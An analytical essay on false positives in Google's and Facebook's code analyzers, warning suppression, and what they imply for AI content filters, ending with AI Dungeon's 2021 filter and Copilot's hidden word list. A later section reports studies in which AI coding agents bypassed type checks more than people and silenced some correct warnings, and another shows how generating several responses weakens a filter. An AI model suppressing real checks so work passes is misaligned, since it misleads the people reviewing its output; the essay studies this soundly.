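The button has also exposed warnings that were correct but badly worded. In 2014 the Error Prone team added a check for a function that inserts values into a message. The function recognizes only the placeholder "%s", while similar functions accept others, such as "%d" for a whole number. If a developer wrote "%d" and supplied one value, the "%d" didn't count as a placeholder, so the analyzer warned of too many arguments. The developer counted one placeholder and one value and concluded that the analyzer was broken. About once a week someone filed a complaint like this, and the analyzer was right every time. The complaints stopped after the team changed the warning to say that the function accepts only "%s".

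If the team had counted only incorrect warnings, it would have found none from this check and had no reason to change it. The case is also a partial answer to the objection that developers dismiss real faults, because here the dismissals led to a better warning. But the team improved the warning only because developers complained about it. If they had ignored it silently, the faults would have stayed in the code and the team would have learned nothing.

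An early version of Google's Tricorder let developers hide the results of particular analyzers, as the FindBugs comments had. When the team removed those settings, developers immediately complained, and their complaints revealed faults that the settings had concealed. For example, one C++ analyzer had also been checking Objective-C files, and developers who used Objective-C had simply hidden its results.

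### Making a fault impossible to write

Some serious faults are hard to detect reliably in ordinary code. SQL injection is an attack on programs that build database queries out of text, as in this line:

```
query = "SELECT name FROM customers WHERE id = " + input
```

If "input" comes from a form on a website, a visitor can get every customer's name by typing "1 OR 1=1", because the database treats those words as part of the command. To catch this, an analyzer has to work out where the text came from, which may depend on code in a distant part of the program.

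Google avoided this question by changing the database library. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) describes a type of text, TrustedSqlString, which developers can build only from fixed text in the program's own source code. The new database functions accept only this type as a query. The program sends the visitor's input separately, and the database treats it as a value, never as a command. If a developer joins the input to the query as in the line above, the program doesn't compile. A simple check also blocks the old database functions and directs developers to the new ones, and a team of experts must approve any exception.

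This rule rejects some safe queries, such as one that includes text from a trusted file. It can still work as a compiler error because the developer has another way to do the same job.

Kern reports that the hundreds of applications using these database functions have had no reported SQL injection faults for more than a decade. Google took a similar approach to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run hostile code in other people's browsers. Hundreds of complex web applications built this way have together averaged less than one reported fault a year. These are Google's own counts, and some faults may have gone unnoticed. Google also notes that attackers may find a mistake in the library itself, but its engineers can then fix it in one or a few places instead of throughout the codebase.

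A programming language can provide the same protection. Older languages such as C and C++ let a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and attackers often exploit such mistakes. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them, largely because its compiler rejects code that it can't show to be safe. Google began to favour such languages for new Android code around 2019, when memory faults made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share had fallen to 24% by 2024 and that in 2025 it fell below 20% for the first time.

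Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with 0.2 for Rust. The Rust figure is based on a single fault, which Google caught before release, in about five million lines. People have also had less time to search the newer code, but neither limitation seems likely to explain such a large gap. The fault was in "unsafe" Rust, the roughly 4% of the Rust code where developers may use riskier operations.

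Rust's strictness doesn't appear to have slowed Google's developers down. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and Google undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Many developers wrote both, although they may have chosen Rust for different kinds of work.

### Which AI filters should block

Google's experience suggests that a filter should block only if it is almost never wrong, and that less accurate filters should warn users or ask them a question. A company could test a new filter as Google tests a compiler error, by running it silently on past requests before letting it block anything. To be 95% confident that a filter meets the earlier standard of 1 false positive in 95,000, the company would have to run it on about 285,000 harmless requests without a false positive.

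Google can wait until a check has no false alarms before making it a compiler error, because testers and reviewers may catch a fault that the compiler lets through, and the company can usually release a corrected version quickly. A chatbot's maker can't take back instructions for a weapon, so it may reasonably block outputs at a false-alarm rate that Google would never allow in a compiler, though users will probably resent it.

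A "Not useful" button would also work less well on a chatbot. Google's developers generally want their code to be correct, so their complaints are evidence about the analyzer. On a chatbot, people who were rightly blocked would click the button too, and the company would have to read a sample of blocked requests to tell their clicks from those of honest users.

The other prediction is that a reliable check should move to where the fault is made. Google moved its checks from a web page to code review, then into the compiler, and finally into the libraries and languages developers use. Part of the benefit comes from timing, which Facebook's experience shows more clearly. In a chatbot, the model produces the harmful answer, so the equivalent step is to train the model not to produce it.

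Training gives a weaker guarantee than a compiler because it only makes harmful answers less likely. Kern also says that safe coding protects well-meaning developers from their own mistakes and isn't meant to stop malicious ones, who can find ways around TrustedSqlString. Training is therefore more likely to replace filters that catch a model's accidental lapses than those meant to stop determined attackers. Even for accidental lapses, the prediction would be wrong if the retrained model refused as many harmless requests as the filter had blocked.

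## Facebook: the same warnings at a different moment

When Google moved its warnings off a dashboard that few engineers visited, it also changed which checks it ran and who repaired the old faults. Facebook came closer to changing only the timing of its warnings. Its analyzer, Infer, came from Monoidics, a startup it bought in 2013. Infer looks for faults that can crash an app, such as code that uses a value without checking that it exists. The cause can be far from the line that crashes. Infer's report on one such fault in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, took 61 steps to explain because the missing value came from several function calls away.

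### From a nightly list to code review

At first the Infer team ran the analyzer every night on all the code in Facebook's Android app. They reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers they thought best able to fix them. The team had worked hard on precision and believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false, which would have met Coverity's target. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) says that developers acted on almost none of the assigned issues.

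The team then had Infer comment on each code change while other developers were reviewing it, and the fix rate rose to more than 70%. The analysis and its rate of false positives stayed the same. Peter O'Hearn, a co-founder of Monoidics, dates this "stark lesson" to 2014 in his talk *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*.

Commenting during review required a much faster analyzer. A full run could take over four hours, so Infer saves its results for each function and reanalyzes only the functions that a change affects. Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues give a target of ten minutes on average in *Moving Fast with Software Verification*. If a comment took an hour or more, the programmer might already have moved on to other work.

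### Switching attention, and whose problem it is

The result surprised the Infer team but not Facebook's developers, who gave two explanations. One was the effort of switching attention. A developer who gets a report about unrelated code has to put aside the current task, work out what the other code does, and later return to the original task. During code review, the author is already thinking about the code.

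The other was relevance, because it is hard to tell who should fix a fault in old code. The person who wrote it may have left the company, and someone who knows the code may not be working on it now. A comment on a new change nearly always reaches the person who just introduced the fault.

The threshold rule from the Coverity case shows how much this extra time can matter. Suppose 80% of reports identify real faults and catching one saves 50 minutes. Checking a report then saves time on average if it takes less than 40 minutes. Ten minutes of reading is well within that limit, but adding half an hour of switching tasks and learning unfamiliar code brings the total to 40 minutes and cancels the saving. Perfect precision would raise the limit only to 50 minutes. An analyzer's makers could therefore spend years removing false positives and gain less than they would by delivering the same reports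 at a better time.

### Old faults and new ones

Facebook compared two periods and didn't randomly assign reports to one method or the other. The first period also had very few cases, although chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If developers had fixed two of 25 issues, the underlying fix rate could plausibly have been as high as 26%, still far below 70%. (Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, put the nightly fix rate at around 20%, but Facebook's own accounts say it was near zero.)

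A more serious problem is that the two periods involved different faults. The nightly run covered the whole app, including code that people had used for months, while the comments in review normally covered only faults that the change introduced. Google has evidence that this matters. It surveyed developers who had met a fault as a compiler error and others who had received a fix for the same kind of fault in existing code. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* reports that the first group considered 74% of the faults real problems, and the second group only 21%. This fits Pugh's view that the old faults left in Google's code were mostly harmless, and the old faults in Facebook's nightly reports may have been too.

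Other things besides the timing may have changed. Calcagno and colleagues say the lists were less effective because of the switch of attention, "amongst other reasons". They also tuned Infer on the Android apps and started with a few kinds of fault to build trust gradually. As at Google, the reviewer could also see the comments.

The episode is therefore good evidence for reporting faults early, because early reports reach the right person before anyone else has caught the fault. It is weaker evidence that switching attention was the main obstacle. A company could test that separately by holding back a random half of its reports on new faults for a week and comparing the fix rates of the two halves.

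### Security warnings

Facebook's security analyzer, Zoncolan, checks more than 100 million lines of code behind the company's website. It looks for ways that text from a user can reach a sensitive operation. For example, it can catch a fault in a form for adding someone to a group. The program built the form's web address by attaching a username to a fixed beginning. An attacker could supply "../../users/delete_user/" as the name, and because ".." means "go up one level" in an address, submitting the form would delete an account instead.

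Who receives a Zoncolan report depends on how reliable the rule behind it is. Security engineers try each new rule on the whole codebase and see every alarm, which they can filter and sort. If a rule proves accurate enough, Zoncolan also applies it to new code changes and alerts an on-call security engineer, who can block the change. Only the most reliable rules produce comments that go straight to the code's author. These comments explain how an attacker could exploit the fault and refer to similar past incidents.

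The warnings go to developers as well as security experts. Facebook's *Zoncolan* (2019) reports more than 1,100 issues in 2018 that needed immediate action. The tool sent 46% of them directly to the code's authors without involving a security engineer. The engineer on call handled 33%, and other security engineers received the remaining 21%, typically after the code had entered the codebase.

Distefano and colleagues credit Zoncolan with detecting 43.3% of severe security bugs, more than either manual reviews or Facebook's bug bounty program. They knew of about 11 bugs that it should have caught but missed. Its "action rate" was above 80%, but this isn't quite comparable with Infer's fix rate. In code review, an action is an edit that makes the report disappear. When a security engineer works through alarms in existing code, asking another team for a fix can also count as an action, and at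 Google's Fixit such requests far outnumbered the fixes.

An action rate of 80% leaves little room for false positives. Facebook's tolerance for them is easier to see in a sister tool for Python code, whose main users are security engineers. Facebook's *Pysa* gives these results for proposed code changes in the first half of 2020:

| Result | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 49 | 15% |
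| Real but less severe | 131 | 40% |
| False positive | 150 | 45% |

Few of the Microsoft developers in Christakis and Bird's survey would have accepted 45%, but Facebook was happy with the tradeoff.

### Why experts can accept more false alarms

The threshold rule implies that a developer who needs 30 minutes to check a report, and would save an hour by catching a real fault, should want at least half of the reports to be real. A security engineer who needs 10 minutes, and whose company would save 20 hours, could break even with one real report in 120. Checking these reports also interrupts security engineers less, because it is their job.

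Security faults are also different because attackers look for them. Facebook's *Mariana Trench* (2021), on a similar analyzer for Android apps, says the company accepts more false positives because it cares about routes through the code that an attacker could exploit, even if normal use rarely reaches them.

Experts also have limited patience. Facebook warns that too many false positives could tire Pysa's users and hide real issues, and the engineer on call for Zoncolan has little time for each alarm.

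Ordinary developers can also be patient with difficult warnings if they have asked for them. Coverity left out concurrency errors because many users couldn't understand the reports. At Facebook, engineers who were about to let parts of the Android app's News Feed run at the same time asked the Infer team for help finding those errors. The result was RacerD, a part of Infer. Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues (2018) report in *RacerD* that developers dealt with more than 2,500 of the tool's warnings, and one of the engineers said the project wouldn't have been "tenable" without Infer.

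Recent studies of AI code reviewers also find that whether developers act on a comment depends on who receives it. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), newcomers to a project acted on 16% of valid comments, compared with 3.3% for the most experienced contributors. Developers were also more likely to act on short comments and on comments that were mostly code, perhaps because they could copy the solution. These are correlations, and newcomers' mistakes may just be easier to fix.

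A suggested fix can slow down code review if it is shown to the wrong person. Meta, Facebook's parent company, built a system that turns reviewers' comments into proposed code. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviews took longer when reviewers saw these proposals. The delay went away when Meta collapsed the proposals in the reviewers' view and left them for the people who wrote the code to handle.

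### What a fix rate measures

In *Move Fast to Fix More Things* (2016), O'Hearn argued for judging analyzers by their fix rate instead of their rate of false positives. Software can count fixes, as it can count Google's effective false positives. Blackshear and colleagues found that even after hours of inspection, programmers and reviewers sometimes couldn't tell whether a RacerD warning was real.

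But people leave correct warnings unfixed for many reasons. Facebook has a check for C++ code that stores a value and never uses it. In theory this check is never wrong, yet developers fixed only 70% of its warnings before the change entered the codebase. Some developers fix a fault in a later change, and some faults start in code that another team owns. Blackshear and colleagues call the missing 30% a "tax" on the fix rate. Developers left 50% of RacerD's warnings unfixed, so they subtracted the 30% tax and estimated that about 20% of the warnings were false, which agreed with the samples they had inspected. The tax probably varies between checks, because in 2015 Facebook put the fix rate for Infer's reports at around 80%, which would be impossible with a 30% tax on all of them.

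Luo and colleagues, who work at Amazon, add that the fix rate is biased toward checks whose warnings are easy to act on. A developer can usually remove a password from the code easily, but replacing a weak encryption method may take weeks or months because another program may depend on the old one. The developer may still learn from the warning and choose a better method in the next project, which the fix rate doesn't measure.

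To look for such learning, Luo and colleagues followed developers for up to a year after their first warning from one of five rules. They counted a "true negative" whenever someone wrote code that a rule covered and followed the rule without a warning. One rule concerned Java programs that open files and don't close them:

| | Developers | Followed the rule unprompted | Fixed after a warning | Left unfixed |
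|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 246 | | 142 | 104 |
| Next relevant code review | 62 | 48 | 4 | 10 |

Among developers who got a warning, the fix rate fell from 58% (142 of 246) to 29% (4 of 14). Most of the developers no longer needed the rule, and those who still got warnings were increasingly the ones who disagreed with it. Someone who looked only at the fix rate would wrongly conclude that the rule had got worse.

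The fix rate settled at around 20% for all five rules, so it couldn't distinguish good rules from bad ones, but developers' behaviour differed by rule. Among developers with at least three relevant reviews, 19% left the file fault in place in at least half of their later reviews. The figure was 81% for a rule that asked them to name the owner of an online storage location, because they didn't always know who the owner was.

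These numbers are small, and Luo and colleagues don't present them as statistically significant. Some of the improvement may not be learning, because the study selected people who had just made a mistake, and many of them would probably have got it right the next time without any warning.

Companies can also count fixes that never happened. Some measures treat a reviewer's comment as resolved once someone edits the line it refers to. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) tested such a measure on invented histories of small Python programs. The measure counted the fault as resolved in 72.9% of the cases where it was still present. Facebook's definition is stricter because it counts a fault as fixed only when the analyzer stops reporting it, but an edit can hide a fault from the analyzer without removing it.

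### Timing, audience and next steps in AI filters

Facebook's experience suggests that people can react very differently to two AI filters with the same error rates. Their reaction probably depends on when the filter interrupts, whom it addresses and whether it offers a next step, as well as on how often it is right.

A user who learns of a problem as soon as they send a request can reword it while it is fresh in their mind. Someone whose AI agent stopped overnight, halfway through a long task, first has to work out what the agent was doing. But early checks use less information, because a filter applied only to the request can't take the model's answer into account.

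A company could send uncertain flags about severe harm to trained reviewers, who can accept many more false alarms than users can. This works only if there are few such flags, and it means employees read private conversations. Users accept a block more easily if the AI tells them which part of the request caused it or offers to help with the rest. Attackers can use the same information, so a company has reason to explain less about a block on weapons than about one on song lyrics.

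For filters, the nearest equivalent of a fix rate would be the share of blocked users who reword their request and get an answer. It would be even less reliable than an analyzer's fix rate, because it would count a successful jailbreak as a fix. A fall in blocks per user would also be ambiguous, because users might have learned what the filter allows, learned to evade it, or stopped asking.

A company could test the prediction by keeping the filter's decisions the same and randomly varying when users see a block and whether the message suggests an alternative. If honest users give up or try to evade the filter equally often in every version, the prediction is wrong, and the company should concentrate on lowering the filter's error rate.

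## Suppression comments: how developers silence warnings and what stays hidden

Facebook's fix rate counts the faults that developers removed, but developers can also leave the code alone and suppress the warning. In the Microsoft survey by Christakis and Bird, 46% of developers said they suppressed warnings in some way. Since 30% of the respondents didn't use analyzers, the share among those who did was probably closer to two-thirds.

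### What a suppression covers

This Python function shares a default between calls on purpose, so that it never fetches the same word's definition twice:

```python
def look_up(word, saved={}):  # pylint: disable=dangerous-default-value
    if word not in saved:
        saved[word] = fetch_definition(word)
    return saved[word]
```

Python ignores everything after the "#", but Pylint recognizes the comment and skips its check for shared defaults here. A suppression comment at the end of an ordinary line covers that line. A comment on its own line covers the rest of the block if it is inside a loop or condition, and the whole file if it is near the top. A setting in the project's configuration file can turn the check off everywhere.

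Developers don't usually suppress warnings across a whole project. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) examined 1,425 Java projects that used FindBugs or its successor, SpotBugs. About one project in six suppressed specific warnings. Of the suppressions in the code itself, 48% covered a single function and 39% covered a class, which is a group of related functions and data. Even in configuration files, where a project-wide rule is easy to write, only about 11% of suppressions covered the whole project.

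### Suppressions that match nothing

*An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted suppression comments in 46 popular open-source Python projects that use Pylint. It found 7,357 suppressions in 6.7 million lines of code, or about one for every six files. One project had 3,200 and 14 projects had none. The count leaves out configuration files, which 26 of the projects also used to filter warnings.

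The researchers then studied ten of the projects in detail. The number of suppressions generally grew as the projects did. It jumped when developers worked through their warnings all at once, fixing some and silencing the rest. One project gained 55 suppressions in a single change. Some of the sharpest falls came when developers deleted code for other reasons. One team removed 199 files, and its suppressions dropped from 530 to 230.

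Pylint can list the warnings that each suppression silences. In the latest version of the ten projects, about half of the suppressions silenced nothing:

| Scope | Suppressions | Matching no current warning |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1,027 | 473 (46%) |
| Block | 674 | 409 (61%) |
| Function | 61 | 29 (48%) |
| Class | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| File | 104 | 38 (37%) |
| All | 1,873 | 952 (50.8%) |

The problem affected all ten projects, but very unevenly, from 3 of 104 suppressions in one project to 136 of 138 in another.

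A suppression can stop matching any warning because someone fixes the code or because the analyzer changes. Of the 952 useless suppressions, 99 used the old name of a check that Pylint's makers had renamed. Improvements to an analyzer can also make a suppression useless. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes a false warning in which the analyzer SonarQube reported a piece of data as unused, although code generated by another tool relied on it. A later version of SonarQube handles this case correctly, so any comment written to silence the old warning no longer has a purpose.

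Developers have little reason to notice useless suppression comments, because they don't affect how the program runs. Pylint can report them, but this option is off by default. Hu and colleagues looked closely at 23 changes in which developers removed suppressions. In nine of them, the suppression disappeared only because the developer was making a larger change for another purpose.

### How an old suppression hides a new fault

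Suppose a colleague moves the saved definitions in the example above into a database and removes the shared default. The function no longer breaks the rule, but the comment stays. A year later, someone else changes the function to return a list of matching entries:

```python
def look_up(word, matches=[]):  # pylint: disable=dangerous-default-value
    matches.extend(search_database(word))
    return matches
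```

This time the shared default is a mistake. A user who looks up "apple" and then "pear" gets the entries for both words the second time. The old comment was someone else's sensible decision about different code, but it now stops Pylint from warning the person who made the mistake.

Hu and colleagues traced 1,537 suppressions through the projects' past versions. In 59 cases, about 4%, a suppression came to hide more warnings than before, at least 184 in total. Six of these suppressions had been useless for a time. One of the six concerned a function in a class based on a library class. When developers switched to a newer version of the library, the comment began to hide a warning about the function, although nobody had edited it.

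Of the 59 suppressions that hid new warnings, 34 covered a whole file, although only 6% of the suppressions in the latest versions were that broad. In one test file, a comment on line 15 silenced three warnings about code that used another object's private data. It later silenced 56 more, all about a different piece of data and at least 264 lines further down. In 36 of the 59 cases, different people made the changes that introduced the suppression and the newly hidden warnings, so the second person may not have known about the comment.

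Hu and colleagues call these cases "potentially unintended" because some developers may have wanted the wider effect. Someone who allows the use of private data in a test file may well want that for the whole file. But the method only detects increases in the number of hidden warnings, so it misses cases where a new fault replaces an old one.

Most of the hidden warnings were probably minor. Across the 46 projects, 35% of suppressions concerned conventions such as naming, 10% concerned bugs and runtime errors, and 0.5% concerned security.

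### Why developers suppress warnings

Hu and colleagues collected reasons from the projects' records, from 11 developers who answered their emails, and from student teams who had to justify each warning they left unfixed. The students' projects used Java and JavaScript.

| Reason | Open-source Python | Student projects |
|---|---|---|
| The warning was false | 31% | 38% |
| The developer agreed with the warning but chose not to fix it | 49% | 9% |
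| The analyzer's settings were unsuitable | 0% | 38% |
| The message was misleading | 6% | 8% |
| The fault was in someone else's code | 4% | 8% |
| Unknown | 11% | 0% |

The false warnings often had a common cause. In the student projects, 51 of them appeared because one analyzer couldn't process a newer JavaScript feature and skipped the lines that used it. A single change to the analyzer would have made all those suppressions unnecessary.

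Unsuitable settings led to suppressions only in the students' JavaScript code. For example, the service they used warned by default about any function with a complexity score above 4, although researchers have proposed a limit of 10. Raising that limit would have been better than silencing each warning. One of the misleading messages was an instruction to rename a function when developers had actually left out the word "new" in front of it, so those who found the advice absurd silenced a correct warning.

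In the Python projects, developers most often understood the warning and disagreed with the rule. One named a function "getvalue" to match a library, although Pylint's naming rule required a different style. Others thought the fix wasn't worth the work, as when Pylint flagged missing documentation on 21 functions that the developers considered self-explanatory.

Liargkovas and colleagues judged that only 4% to 5% of the suppressions in their samples concerned false positives, but they counted warnings based on a wrong assumption about the code separately. For instance, FindBugs warns about a class that defines when two objects are equal but doesn't define a matching "hash code", even if the class doesn't need one. Adding this group brings the share to 45% in configuration files and 38% in the code itself, which is close to the student figure. Both studies relied heavily on researchers' reading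 of the code, so the shares are approximate.

More worryingly, Liargkovas and colleagues found that 28% of the suppressions in the code hid real problems that would have been easy to fix. They suggest that some of these comments served as reminders to fix the problem later. If so, the developer must remember to look for them, because the analyzer no longer reports the problem.

### Why many suppressions are reasonable

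Suppressing known false alarms makes the remaining warnings more useful. Suppose an analyzer reports 40 warnings. A team has already judged 30 of them false, and 8 of the 10 new ones are real. Only 20% of the list is worth acting on, the level at which the developer in the Coverity example would stop checking. If the team silences the 30 old warnings, the share rises to 80%. Hu and colleagues therefore say developers shouldn't feel bad about using suppressions.

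Suppressing a warning may also be better than fixing it, because a developer can sometimes satisfy an analyzer only by rewriting a lot of working code. *LLM-Based Repair of Static Nullability Errors* (2025), which covers warnings about missing values in Java, calls suppression "practical and desirable" in such cases.

Silencing warnings that nobody has examined is harder to defend. In *Designing UIs for Static Analysis Tools*, Tiganov, Nguyen Quang Do and Ali describe a study of 87 developers at Software AG. To save time, 44% of them marked warnings as false based only on their type. Some also suppressed or ignored warnings whose descriptions they didn't understand.

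This habit can make sense if the developer knows the analyzer well. Software AG's engineers had learned which library functions the analyzer handled badly, and they dismissed warnings involving those functions. By the threshold rule from the Coverity case, dismissing a whole type of warning saves time if few enough of those warnings are real. But a developer who has never checked any of them can't tell how many are real.

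### Do AI coding agents silence warnings?

AI agents that write code face the same choice between fixing a fault and silencing the check. The best evidence that they take shortcuts concerns TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which developers can declare what type of value each variable holds. The compiler then reports mistakes such as treating a number as text. If a developer declares the type as "any", the compiler accepts almost anything the program does with that value, which silences many of the errors a suppression comment would.

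*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 proposed code changes by AI agents with 269 by people, all involving types. The agents added the "any" type, which bypasses the compiler's checks, nine times as often as people did, averaging 2.16 times per change compared with 0.24. They also used two other features that bypass these checks more often. Projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' changes and 25.3% of the human ones, so reviewers evidently didn't treat these shortcuts as a reason to reject agents' work in general.

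The ninefold figure probably overstates the difference in habits. It is an average per change, not per line of code, so agents that made larger changes would score higher for that reason alone. The numbers also varied so much between changes that the gap between the two groups is small by a standard measure of effect size. Agents differed from each other too, and GitHub Copilot removed "any" more often than it added it. The data are from 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since then.

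Other researchers have built agents that suppress warnings on purpose. Joos and colleagues gave theirs 1,000 SonarQube warnings from Java projects and had it fix the correct ones and silence the false ones. It judged 304 to be false. They checked 100 of those judgements by hand and found 19 wrong. In the sample they checked, which had one warning for each rule, the agent silenced 19 of 205 correct warnings, or about 9%. It ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so a current model might do better.

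Their system accepts a change if the program still compiles, the warning disappears, no new ones appear, and the program's tests pass. A comment that silences a real fault meets these conditions because it doesn't change what the program does. Of the agent's 304 suppressions, 303 passed these checks. Checks like these can catch a bad fix but not a bad suppression, so someone has to review the suppressions separately.

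The agents in *AgenticTyper* (2026), which add type information to older software, make that review easier. If they can't resolve an error without changing how the program behaves, they insert a suppression comment and mark any actual bug for a person to examine. The comment, TypeScript's "@ts-expect-error", also addresses one cause of stale suppressions, because the compiler reports an error if someone fixes the line but leaves the comment in place.

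None of these studies shows that agents working on their own write more suppression comments than people do. But the TypeScript study suggests that agents in 2025 bypassed checks more readily, which would matter more for an agent that could change the settings of its own safety filter.

### Exemptions from AI filters

Developers' habits suggest that users who can silence an AI filter will often silence more than the case in front of them, and that the exemption will remain after the reason for it is gone. The evidence is stronger that exemptions remain too long than that they are too broad. Half of the suppressions in the ten projects Hu and colleagues studied no longer matched any warning, but most covered only a line or a block. Developers could easily silence a single line, and they often did. Users are more likely to create broad exemptions if they can only turn off a filter for a whole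 category, or if a narrow exemption means they will have to answer the same question again later. The allow-rules that let an AI agent take some actions without asking may have this second problem.

Suppose a hospital gets a filter's violence category turned off because it keeps blocking doctors' descriptions of injuries. The doctors needed an exemption only for medical notes, but the hospital now has one for all violent content. Two years later, the hospital uses the same account for a public chatbot. The violence category is still off, and the people who set up the chatbot may not know that anyone turned it off.

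A forgotten exemption is also more dangerous in a filter than in an analyzer, because attackers can look for gaps in a filter and send their requests through them. A new bug appears under an old analyzer suppression only by accident, and this was fairly rare in Hu and colleagues' data.

Silencing a filter also hides its mistakes from the people who could correct them. A click on Google's "Not useful" button counts against the analyzer, but its makers may never learn of a suppression comment in someone else's code. A company that lets users exempt themselves could record the blocked request behind each exemption, make the exemption expire after a few months, and ask the user whether they still need it. The answers and the filter's logs would test the prediction, which would be wrong if most exemptions were about as narrow as the requests that prompted them and users removed them once they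 were no longer needed.

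## Word-matching filters on chatbots and code assistants

Most chatbot users can't silence the filter the way a developer silences Pylint. If the filter blocks a request by mistake, they can reword the request, complain or leave. Word-matching filters are useful for studying these reactions because anyone can recognize the sillier mistakes such filters make.

### How a word-matching filter decides

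The simplest filter of this kind blocks a text if any of its words is on a list. If the list contains "poison", the filter blocks "My dog ate rat poison, what should I do?" but allows "What could I slip into my neighbour's tea to make him ill?"

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it, as in "'Poison' has six letters". A looser version of this distinction matters for filters, because people often refer to something harmful without doing or requesting any harm. A word-matching filter checks only the words, so it can't tell the dog owner from a poisoner if both type the same word.

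Unlike a classifier, a word list has no threshold to adjust, so designers who want fewer mistaken blocks have to shorten the list or require a combination of words. For example, a filter against sexual content involving children might look for a sexual word together with a number under 18 followed by "year-old". This rule would allow most stories about children and most stories about sex, but would block a story in which two adults have sex and one owns an 8-year-old laptop.

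### AI Dungeon in April 2021

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which the player types what a character does and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a Utah startup, launched it in December 2019 and in July 2020 moved it to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful model. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI required most of its customers to use filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but did not require this of Latitude.

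Latitude had already tried word filters. An optional "safe mode" removed the model's suggestions if they contained certain words. Some players found that this improved the erotic writing, because the model used more analogies and euphemisms. Players also noticed that, for a time in 2020, the game was replacing "rape" with "respect".

OpenAI and Latitude disagree about who raised the problem that led to the 2021 filter. OpenAI told Wired that its new monitoring system had found players whose words made the game generate sexual scenes involving children, and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude says in *OpenAI and Filters*, a 2023 apology from AI Dungeon, that it learned of such stories itself and took the matter to OpenAI. Latitude then had to adopt OpenAI's filter, which also restricted sex and fantasy violence in general, or build its own very quickly, and it chose to build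 one.

The company turned on the filter without warning on 26 April 2021, and players began to see the message "The AI doesn't know what to say". The next day, according to Utah Business, the company explained that it was testing a system against sexual content involving minors. By then players had begun to speculate about censorship and privacy.

Players soon found obvious mistakes. The filter flagged an "8-year-old laptop". Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reports one player's account that it flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, just after a swear word. In another of that player's stories, a mother couldn't hug her children goodbye before work. TechSpot found a complaint that the filter had blocked the phrase "stupid green-jacket-wearing British boy". Other players posted screenshots of scenes that the filter should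 have caught but missed.

The filter may have done more than match words. Latitude called it a "model" at the time and a "simple filter" later, while Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes a blocklist and keyword searches. But flagging the laptop is the kind of mistake you would expect from a rule about ages.

A rule that flags any story containing both sexual words and a child's age works especially badly in a game with so much sexual content. One player analysed 188,000 AI Dungeon stories and found words suggesting explicit sex in 31% of them. If 10% of all stories mention a child's age, and the two are unrelated, the rule would flag about 3% of stories even if none were abusive. OpenAI put the game's audience at more than 20,000 players a day, so if each wrote one story a day, the rule would produce about 620 false flags daily.

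### Readers and bans

Latitude's staff read flagged stories, including private ones. If a flag seemed correct, they might also look through the player's other stories. Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, told Vice that this happened in "very few cases", but many players had used the game for erotica they never meant to share. One had used it to cope with having been sexually abused as a child.

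Players had other reasons to worry about privacy. Around the same time, a security researcher revealed a flaw, since fixed, that had made every story in the game accessible to outsiders. A month later, about 100 excerpts from stories appeared on the message board 4chan. In AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident*, Latitude traced the excerpts to a company called Taskup and said it had never used Taskup for moderation.

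The first version of the filter also banned players automatically, sometimes by mistake. Some players lost their accounts over text that the model had written because it had learned from unsafe material. Latitude had trained OpenAI's model further on a collection of stories to adapt it to the game, and players discovered that the collection contained unsafe material. Latitude removed this material and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's original model had learned from unsafe text too.

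### What Latitude changed

In August 2021 Latitude stopped having staff read private stories. By then OpenAI required Latitude to use OpenAI's own filter, and the two companies agreed on an early fallback, in which a request that triggered the filter would go to one of Latitude's models instead of stopping the game. Players got slower responses, but a false positive no longer ended their story. OpenAI's filter now kept certain requests away from OpenAI's model but did not necessarily prevent the content, because Latitude's policies allowed more than OpenAI's did.

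Latitude later changed its main AI supplier and ended all penalties for private play. According to Latitude's *What triggers the AI filter?*, the only intended trigger is now content that suggests, promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. For other content, players choose one of three safety levels, and an outside company's AI model scores the game's output against that level.

Players rarely notice one change in AI Dungeon. *How does content moderation work?* explains that the game generates several responses to each action, and if one fails the filter, the player gets another. Suppose the filter wrongly rejects 10% of harmless responses and its mistakes are independent. If the game generates three harmless responses per turn, the filter will reject all three only about once in 1,000 turns (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so an honest player will rarely notice how often it makes mistakes.

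The same method also makes the filter easier to get past. If all three responses are harmful and the filter catches 95% of harmful text, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, compared with 5% for a single response. Both effects are smaller in practice because three continuations of the same story resemble each other, so the filter will tend to make the same mistake on all of them. If none of the responses passes, the player sees an explanation and suggestions for continuing.

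Latitude says that players now rarely have trouble with its filters. That is the company's own judgement, and it gives no figures.

### The hidden word list in GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that it contained a hidden list of 1,170 words. Copilot wouldn't respond to input or show suggestions containing any of them. NYU's *Banned* says the list included offensive terms, but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries were there to save the company embarrassment, not to protect users.

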